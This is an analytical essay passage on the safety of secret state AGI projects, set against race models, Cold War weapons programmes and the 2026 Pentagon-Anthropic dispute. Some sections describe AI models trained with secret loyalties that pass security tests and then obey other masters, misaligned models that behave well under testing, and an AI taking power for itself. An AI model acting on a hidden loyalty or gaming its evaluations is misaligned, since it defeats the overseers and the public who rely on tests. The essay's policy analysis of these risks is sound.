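A race between secret projects is most like the case in which each team knows only its own capability, so secrecy could make matters better or worse. In another chapter of the 2025 collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for more openness. She thinks the most dangerous period is a long wait for AGI in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She recommends faster development with visible signs of progress, such as published test results and the size of computing clusters.

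The race model does not include the war by miscalculation that Kreps fears. She and Armstrong's group could both be right, since publishing a test result might calm a nervous government and also show a trailing team that it was close enough to catch up by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

### Does safety always cost speed?

The model's pessimistic results depend on the score *c* − *s*, which every precaution lowers. But some safety work makes a product better. One reader in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggested that teams would need to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to work well in the real world. DeepSeek's experience fits this, since aligning V3 with human preferences also made it more useful.

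Competition may also reward safety. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes "races to the top" in which companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and make safer products. Competing on safer products works only if customers want safety and can recognise it.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that raising safety from 0 to 0.5 doesn't slow a team down, so no team gains by going below *s* = 0.5. A leader ahead by 0.2 can then keep its safety at 0.7, which makes the probability of disaster 0.3 instead of 0.6. The probability is also 0.3 if the second team cares nothing for safety, as long as it keeps the precautions that don't slow it down.

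The precautions that help to sell a product may not be the ones that prevent a disaster. Customers notice if a model gives rude or useless answers, but they can't easily tell if it would behave badly once nobody could switch it off. Developers may have to test for months, delay a release or stop a training run to find out, and all of these take time. Brundage points out that companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months, while outside testers now typically get days or weeks. An intelligence agency would face even less pressure from customers, though its officers would still want software that worked.

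The discussion in *AI arms race* also raised the idea of adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that enforced a minimum safety level of 0.5 on every team would have the same effect as free safety. The leader could again keep its safety level at 0.7, because the second team could not legally go below 0.5.

A safety rule that exempts a secret agency could make disaster more likely. If the leading company must keep its safety at 0.5 and a careless agency is 0.2 behind, the agency wins and disaster is certain. Without the rule, the company could have cut its safety to 0.2 and had a one-in-five chance of success. This case is extreme, because it assumes that the agency takes no precautions and is close enough to win, but it is a good reason for a government to apply safety rules to its own projects too.

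Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out unequal enmities, vague information and a race that unfolds over time. In their model, a team cannot slow down after a narrow escape, merge with a rival or steal a rival's work. Nor can it sabotage the leader, though a state falling behind might do so. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Because of these omissions, the model's percentages are useless as forecasts. The model is more useful for identifying which changes, such as a longer lead or less enmity, should reduce the risk.

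### Would a state be more afraid of losing control?

Katzke and Futerman give a reason to expect governments to be careful. States put their own survival first, and an AI powerful enough to defeat other countries' armies could also overthrow the government that built it if that government lost control. A well-informed state should therefore want to develop such a system slowly or not at all. Armed forces are also used to strict chains of command. Brundage expects risk aversion, slow purchasing and a strong preference for human control to delay the use of AI in national security, but he thinks competition will eventually make delay intolerable.

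However, a state that fears losing control because it wants to survive also fears its rivals for the same reason. Katzke and Futerman assume that being at an adversary's mercy is as bad for a state as human extinction. In the race model, that assumption sets enmity, *e*, to its maximum of 1. Companies in the same country probably have lower enmity, because the loser's owners and staff don't expect the winner to conquer them.

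In their example, a state rationally takes a terrible risk. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of its AI. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it would count as a total loss. So it goes ahead, as the cadets at West Point told Chalmers it would.

Katzke and Futerman do not think a race is inevitable, because they believe each state would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their illustration, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better if *q* is more than 1/9. On these numbers, even far from perfect inspections could be enough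 to prevent a race.

But these numbers apply only if officials already agree about the danger. If they thought AI was easy to control, they might value winning alone at 20 points instead of 2, and each side would then want to race no matter what the other did. Government officials could hold either belief, so states' interest in survival is only moderate evidence that an agency would be careful.

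### Seizing power with an AI that works

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for worrying about how powerful AI would be used in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Today a coup needs the help of many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could do these people's jobs, so a very small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy.

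A head of government or a military commander could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Unlike soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order, systems trained to obey would carry it out. A government could do this with models it bought. But a supplier can set limits on how its models are used, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon, whereas an agency that trains its own model sets those limits itself.

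The people who develop an AI could also give it a secret loyalty. They might train the software for military robots to pass every security test, then take orders from somebody else once the army had deployed the robots. A company's executives or the head of a secret laboratory would be well placed to do this. An intelligence agency has specialists in finding traitors, which would make such a plot harder, but few outside experts would be able to inspect its model.

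Another route is exclusive access to the most advanced AI. If only a handful of people had it, they might get much better than anyone else at hacking, persuasion, planning and designing weapons, and increase their power step by step until nobody could stop them. A black-budget agency comes closest to exclusive access by design, because it would have no customers and no reason to let outsiders use its best model. A company usually wants to sell its best model before a rival sells a better one.

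Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to make a coup harder by enforcing rules against misuse, searching their models for hidden loyalties and sharing access among several parties. For the same reason, they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These are sensible precautions, but an agency working in secret would struggle to share access or invite independent auditors.

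How carefully an AI is built and what it is used for are harder to separate in a coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who tried to seize power with AI would probably make it easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust it with the job and couldn't easily have other people watch over it. The same commenter noted that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, that would suggest its alignment had worked.

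### One state-run project or several?

In the race model, going from five teams to two cuts the probability of disaster from 67% to 42% when enmity is 0.5, μ is 1 and every team's capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams for this reason. Forethought agrees that a single Western project would reduce racing among Western companies. But teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them.

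The effect on China is harder to predict. The United States might gain a longer lead by pooling the companies' computers, which could give it time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and a shortage of competing ideas might also slow an American project. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it very difficult to pause.

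Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, but it would attract more determined thieves. If it grew bigger than all the separate projects combined, it would also have more staff and buildings for spies to target.

The main concern in Forethought's note is concentration of power. A single project would have no Western rival able to expose its misconduct, and people inside it could more easily hide a secret loyalty. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The government could promise to let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but a later government could withdraw that promise, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. The note tentatively concludes that a single project would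 probably do more harm than good, and it cautions against being very confident that centralising would be good.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers a project run by several democracies. A temporary monopoly would let the members slow down, and even a few months could be very valuable. Each country would insist on checks because it feared being dominated by the others. The note also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random.

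In the proposed version, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members, so the Americans would have to persuade at least five other countries. Half of the computing hardware would be outside the United States, and every founding member's leaders would be able to shut down the data centres. This arrangement would be a much stronger restraint than one government's promise, although American leaders might never accept it. The author has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

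How much the builder's aims matter depends on how far ahead the winner gets. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI progress sped up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. It also considers a case where not much happens, because competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. Premise 7 is strong in the first case and rather weak in the second.

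### Elected governments and companies

People who favour a government project reply that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution, which divides power among Congress, the president and the courts. The Supreme Court blocked Truman's seizure of steel mills, which shows that these checks can work even in wartime.

Katzke and Futerman answer that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people controlling it the same advantage at home, and the constitution would then hold only if they chose to respect it. They add that a government in a race would build the AI quickly, in secret and without asking the public, so winning would not make the result democratic. Elections are also years apart, and a small group might need only months to gain power that an election could not take away.

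Accountability in a democracy depends on whether someone outside a project can learn what it is doing and stop it. An openly funded national project is fairly accountable, because Congress can question its managers in public and refuse it money, and opponents can go to court. An agency with a secret budget is much less accountable, because only a few legislators and officials would be allowed to know about the project, and they would depend on the agency for most of their information. A company's owners don't answer to voters, and the company can keep its best model to itself for a while. But rivals want to hire its staff, customers can leave, and the government can send investigators into its offices if it breaks the law.

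## How secret state programmes have handled danger

States have run secret programmes that could have killed very large numbers of people. Premise 6 is that an agency would care less about safety than civilian developers do, and the records of these programmes are a better test of it than general impressions of how bureaucracies behave. Four widely differing examples are the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet biological weapons programme, the handling of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the US Navy's nuclear reactors.

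### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might make the neighbouring air fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theory division at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that Robert Oppenheimer thought this "a terrible possibility" and went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe said he meanwhile worked on the problem, found the reaction extremely unlikely and soon convinced Teller. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023) dates Oppenheimer's journey to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke,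 2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's account better.

Teller later had Emil Konopinski, a physicist at Los Alamos, make a fuller calculation. The version that survives is a classified report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. They reasoned that the burning could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it. Electrons in very hot air give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The report's "safety factor" compares the two rates:

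safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production.

If the safety factor stays above 1, the nuclear reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In their worst case, any two nuclei that touched would fuse and release the most energy possible. Even then, the lowest safety factor was about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees.

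A margin of 1.6 sounds thin, but no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The fast particles from fusion would travel about 57 metres, so they would escape from a smaller fireball before they had heated it. A sphere of air with that radius contains about 3.1 × 10³¹ nuclei, and at the dangerous temperature each has an average energy of 15 million electronvolts (MeV):

3.1 × 10³¹ × 15 MeV ≈ 4.7 × 10³² MeV ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁹ joules.

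The first atomic bomb, which the Army exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, released about 8.4 × 10¹³ joules. Heating the nuclei would have taken all the energy of about 900,000 such bombs. Konopinski and his colleagues thought that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would heat the air this way, which raises the number to 90 million. Bethe gave the public a simpler argument in a 1946 article, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. He argued that the material around the bomb would be much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions would be rarer there than in stars, which burn very slowly.

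The written report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Bethe and Konopinski had done calculations beforehand, and Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain by the time of Trinity. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out, however, that the report leaves open a "distant" chance of some more complicated kind of burning and recommends more work, partly because the argument lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began to provide experimental evidence in the early 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, security rules meant that nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered.

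The popular story that Compton set a strict limit on risk is poor evidence that the project had an agreed limit, because no known calculation produces a figure like the one in the story. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, but that the calculated figure was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's reply that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. Bethe also said that Compton had never seen his calculations.

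This episode still counts against premise 6. A member of staff raised the danger, the leaders took it seriously, and good physicists tried to work out the worst case. They did this in wartime, when they feared Germany might get the bomb first. But nobody outside the project checked their work, and Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no sign that they told the civilian leadership.

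The project was less careful with smaller dangers to other people. One reader of *Snowdenizing UFAI* cited the ignition calculation as proof that bureaucracies can listen to warnings, but feared that the builders of an AI would check more thoroughly that it was safe for themselves than for everyone else. The Trinity test supports both points. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked. When a storm threatened the test, the managers delayed it by only an hour and a half, until just before dawn. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes this choice as trading some security for safety and diplomacy. The Army had soldiers ready to evacuate nearby ranches, but evacuated nobody, and fallout burned cattle.

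Nine years later, American bomb designers got a different calculation wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* gives the expected yield of the hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954 as four to six megatons (a megaton has the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). The actual yield was about 15 megatons, because a form of lithium the designers had thought was inert took part in the reaction. The fallout poisoned several hundred people, including Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

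### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and killed at least 66 people.

The usual explanation of the accident comes from Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he writes that workers removed a clogged filter from the exhaust of a machine that dried anthrax. The supervisor left a note about it but did not enter it in the logbook. The next shift read the logbook, found nothing unusual and started the machine. Alibek was not there, and he dates the accident a few days too early, but his account is plausible because missed messages at shift changes are a common cause of industrial accidents.

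Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because farm animals in the region sometimes caught anthrax. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records, and Soviet doctors repeated the meat story to American scientists in 1988. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied the case for the American government, thought for years that the story might be true.

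Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. The damage was mainly in the chest, which meant that the victims had breathed in the spores rather than eaten them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city that year and again in 1993. They asked survivors and relatives where each victim had been in the daytime on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. Meselson and his colleagues mapped the cases in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) and estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

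Workers at the Soviet anthrax plant had vaccines, but people downwind did not know that it made anthrax. After the accident, the government moved production to Kazakhstan and continued. It could not admit the accident without admitting that it had broken the treaty banning biological weapons, and the treaty had no inspections, so outsiders did not get the evidence until thirteen years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

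In the same week, on 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a privately owned power station in Pennsylvania. Reporters were there within hours, and that October a presidential commission published a detailed criticism of the company that ran it and of the government regulator. Private ownership did not prevent the accident, but the public learned within seven months what had gone wrong.

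### Accidents with American nuclear weapons

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and three of its eight crew died. Each bomb had a yield of nearly four megatons, about 190 times that of Trinity. The break-up pulled the safety pins out of one bomb. Its parachute opened as it fell, and most of the steps towards an explosion took place in order, but a switch that the crew had left on "safe" prevented the last one.

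Parker Jones was a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the bombs' electrical parts. In 1969 he wrote that this one simple, low-voltage switch had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. He thought that a short circuit as the plane broke up could easily have bypassed it. The Air Force had told the public that the bombs were unarmed. Jones's memo stayed secret until the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it in 2013.

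The Pentagon acknowledges 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This record rules out a very high risk of explosion per accident, but not a risk of several per cent. If each accident had carried a 9% chance of an explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would have been 0.91³² ≈ 5%. Good design probably explains much of the outcome, but Jones makes it hard to believe that luck played no part.

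The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the military's close calls in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and compared two theories. According to the first, an organisation can run a dangerous technology safely if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people hard and learn from mistakes. According to the second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, some systems are so complicated, and their parts affect one another so quickly, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. Sagan found more support for the second.

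In one of his cases, from the Cuban Missile Crisis, an alarm meant to protect military bases caused the danger. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired it wrongly, so it gave the signal for war. Pilots were starting to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons when an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

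Sagan thought the armed forces learned slowly from such events because of secrecy and their own interests. Commanders earned promotion for keeping their forces ready for war. After a near miss, they had reason to blame one person, or to say the outcome proved that the safeguards worked, rather than question the procedures. Secrecy kept the details from other units and from critics who had no career at stake.

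By the early 1970s, engineers at Sandia had designed a much safer electrical system for nuclear weapons, which isolates the detonators until it receives a distinctive signal and has parts that fail harmlessly in a fire. But the armed forces preferred to spend money on new bombs rather than on fitting the system to older ones. When three physicists reviewed the arsenal for Congress in 1990, only about half of the weapons had it.

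### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy's nuclear reactors have a far better record. Admiral Hyman Rickover started the programme in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. By the Navy's own count, its reactors have since run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accidental release of radioactivity that harmed anyone. Two nuclear submarines sank, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, killing 228 people, but the Navy does not think a reactor accident sank either of them. *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down during an emergency, though, and the crew could not restart it in time to help them reach the surface. The Navy later approved a faster restart procedure.

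Rickover's office was responsible for each reactor from its design to the disposal of its fuel, so it could not save money on construction and leave the consequences to somebody else. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which made him hard for other admirals to overrule. He interviewed every officer who wanted to run a reactor. Crews trained on working reactors on land, took written exams and had to requalify regularly. Shipyard inspectors and submarine captains reported directly to him.

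Rickover also gave up performance for reliability. A second submarine, *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which promised greater efficiency. The reactor leaked and was difficult to repair, so he replaced it with the heavier water-cooled type. The crew lived a few metres from the reactor, and Rickover went on the first sea trials of most of the submarines.

Other military reactors had much worse safety records. On 3 January 1961, an operator at a small experimental Army reactor in Idaho pulled a control rod out too far, and the resulting explosion killed all three men on duty. The design allowed a single rod to cause such an explosion. That July, the cooling system of the Soviet submarine *K-19* failed at sea, and eight of the men who repaired it died of radiation within weeks. In 1985, a reactor on another Soviet submarine exploded during refuelling and killed ten people.

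All the reactors in these comparisons belonged to armed forces and used broadly similar technology, so the differences in safety must have come from something other than military ownership, such as Rickover's rules, better funding or the pressure on Soviet shipyards to catch up. American power companies drew a similar conclusion after Three Mile Island, when they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and chose the first captain of *Nautilus* to lead it.

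The arrangement also had weaknesses. Naval reactors do not need a licence from the civilian nuclear regulator. The regulator's expert advisers review the designs, but the programme does most of the daily inspection itself. In 2014 the Navy found that instructors at a reactor training site in South Carolina had been passing round exam answers for years.

### Who can object, and to whom

Staff in the Manhattan Project could raise a technical danger more easily than a moral one. When Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, the question got immediate attention. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms, but it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and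 had to keep his reasons to himself. The managers of a secret AI project might likewise welcome a report that their model had a fault but ignore an objection to their plans for it.

*Snowdenizing UFAI*, written after Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA, proposes that AI researchers sign a pledge before any agency hires them. They would promise to oppose unsafe AGI work inside their organisation, with outside allies or, if necessary, by telling the public. The proposal relies more on managers' fear of leaks than on the leaks themselves. Managers who could not trust their staff would vet people more strictly and add rules, such as requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opened a sensitive file, and these measures would slow the project.

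The most convincing objection in the discussion was that an agency would hire people who hadn't signed. A project that rejected everyone who had publicly worried about safety would be more dangerous. Others thought that a leak would make the government hurry and hide the work better. One commenter pointed out that about 5 million Americans had security clearances but only 10 or 20 had leaked secrets for ethical reasons in two decades. At that average rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have one such leak in 5,000 to 10,000 years. People who saw something alarming would speak up more often than the average person with a clearance, but the figures suggest that it would be unwise to rely on a whistleblower like Snowden.

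Cleared staff in the United States have a narrow official route for raising concerns. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Rules from 2012 and 2014 forbid agencies from punishing employees who use this route, including by revoking their clearance, and Congress extended similar protection to contractors in 2018. But courts are reluctant to overrule clearance decisions, so the protection depends heavily on the inspectors general.

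The legal definition of an urgent concern also excludes disagreements about public policy. An engineer with proof of a falsified safety test would probably qualify, but one who only thought the tests could not detect a dangerous model might not, even though that warning could be more important. Anyone who took classified details to a journalist or an outside researcher, as the pledge requires as a last resort, would have no such protection and could go to prison.

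### Four records compared

| | Ignition question | Soviet anthrax | US nuclear weapons | US naval reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would failure hurt the builders? | Yes, everyone | Less than the neighbours | Air crews, but rarely senior commanders | Yes, the crews |
| Independent inspection | None | None | Little before 1990 | Some |
| One office responsible for safety | Informally | Not visibly | No, laboratories and armed forces shared it | Yes |
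| Could staff object? | Yes, on technical matters | At great risk | Yes, but changes took decades | They had to report faults |
| Time pressure | War and Potsdam | Military production | Constant readiness | Strong, but Rickover could resist it |

The programmes with the best and worst safety records were both run by armed forces, and both kept a great deal secret, so military ownership alone does not predict safety. Shared danger seems to help, but it was not enough to protect the Soviet submariners, who also lived beside their reactors. Independent inspection cannot be essential, since the ignition calculation was right without it. But that calculation was a single question that a few physicists could settle on paper. A reactor or an arsenal needs thousands of people to be careful every day for decades.

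Four selected cases can disprove the claim that military builders always neglect safety, but they cannot show how often it happens. Three of the cases are nuclear, and all four are famous, so they leave out secret programmes that succeeded quietly or hid their accidents well. The conditions in the table also tend to occur together, so the cases cannot show how much each one contributes. They do make it reasonable, before assuming the worst of an agency because it is military, to ask who would suffer from its mistakes and who could stop its work.

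### What an AI builder could not copy

The physicists at Los Alamos could assume the worst for every uncertain number and still show that the air would not burn, because they had a well-tested theory of what drives fusion and what stops it. AI developers have no comparable theory of when a capable model will escape control. According to *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), the physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark wants calculations like Compton's before AI companies go further. Such calculations would be valuable for making developers state their assumptions, but at present the resulting probability would rest largely on judgement. Even the original "Compton" figure seems to have had no real calculation behind it.

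Rickover's methods also depended on warnings of failure. A reactor usually leaks, overheats or wears out in ways that instruments can detect, and engineers can run the same design on land for years before a crew takes it to sea. A misaligned model might behave well in every test because it has learned what testers reward, or because the tests don't give it the access it will have in use. Its first visible failure could then be serious. Faults in weaker models give some warning, but a more capable model may fail in a new way, much as the lithium reacted unexpectedly in 1954.

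The danger of losing control of an AI would also make an agency's staff cautious only if they believed in it. The Los Alamos physicists understood that igniting the atmosphere would kill them too. Officials who think they can control their model would see little personal risk in skipping a test. If the model did harm people in another country, those officials might be as safe as the vaccinated workers at Compound 19 were.

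## What the Pentagon and the AI companies did about safety in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon and the leading AI companies made several public decisions about AI safety. Premise 6 is that an agency would care less about safety than civilian developers do, and these decisions are more direct evidence about it than any Cold War programme. The comparison is uneven, though, because the companies were training models and the Pentagon was mostly buying them.

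### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to give up the two exceptions.

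Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population. He had no objection in principle to autonomous weapons, which he thought might prove critical to national defence, but he said current models were not reliable enough to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

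According to Amodei, officials threatened to remove Claude from Pentagon systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its limits. He called the last two threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. An unnamed official had told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand". On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

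The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about how Claude could be used, not about alignment. Neither claimed that Claude had picked up goals its developers did not intend, and if Anthropic had given in, it could have trained the next Claude just as carefully. The Pentagon did worry that Claude might refuse an order during an operation. But a model that refuses because Anthropic trained it to is doing what its developers intended, and the Pentagon objected that those developers did not work for it.

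### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's main argument was that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports the Pentagon's position that, once it has acquired a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose. A rifle maker, for example, has no say in how an army uses its rifles after the sale. Americans elect the president and Congress, but nobody outside Anthropic chose its managers. Commanders would also struggle to plan an operation around software that might refuse to take part.

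Anthropic accepted some of this. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use. The armed forces were then engaged in major combat operations, and he promised to keep supplying them with Claude at a nominal price until they could switch to another company's model.

The democratic objection is a good reason to let the Pentagon change suppliers, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for declining the work, since businesses may normally turn down government contracts. The objection also carries more weight where elected politicians have made a decision. Congress has neither approved nor banned much of what AI now makes possible with purchased data, so "any lawful use" covers practices on which it has never taken a position. However, a limit that a company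 sets for itself protects the public only as long as its managers keep it.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each use in a separate court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked the label under the first law. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, which violated its right to free speech. She rejected the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to models on national security systems. She noted that the government was still discussing using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work, which would make little sense if officials feared sabotage. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes.

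A federal appeals court in Washington then upheld the label under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that one possible operation would break its terms of use, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson,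 thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court read the second law as requiring no motive. It did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none.

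On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A Trump-aligned group used the company's own warnings about frontier AI against it (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar other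 federal agencies from using it.

The rulings are poor evidence about whether the Pentagon is careless, but they matter a good deal to its suppliers. An honest refusal on safety grounds can now be a lawful reason to exclude a company, at least until the full court decides.

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around when Hegseth announced the label. Amodei said that even OpenAI later called the deal confusing. By OpenAI's account, the agreement allows all lawful purposes and includes safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. These safeguards rest largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, so they give OpenAI less independent control over use than Anthropic wanted. Hegseth gave his officials 180 days from 9 January to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so Google and xAI, the Pentagon's other main suppliers,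 have presumably accepted that term too.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended this approach to all the national security agencies. Agencies must make sure no company can switch off, weaken or block an AI system that the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people saw this rule as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

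The same order directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, but allows them to develop their own if security or the mission rules that out. An agency that developed its own AI would have no AI supplier that could refuse its requests.

### "Speed Wins"

The demand for "any lawful use" comes from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He said the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

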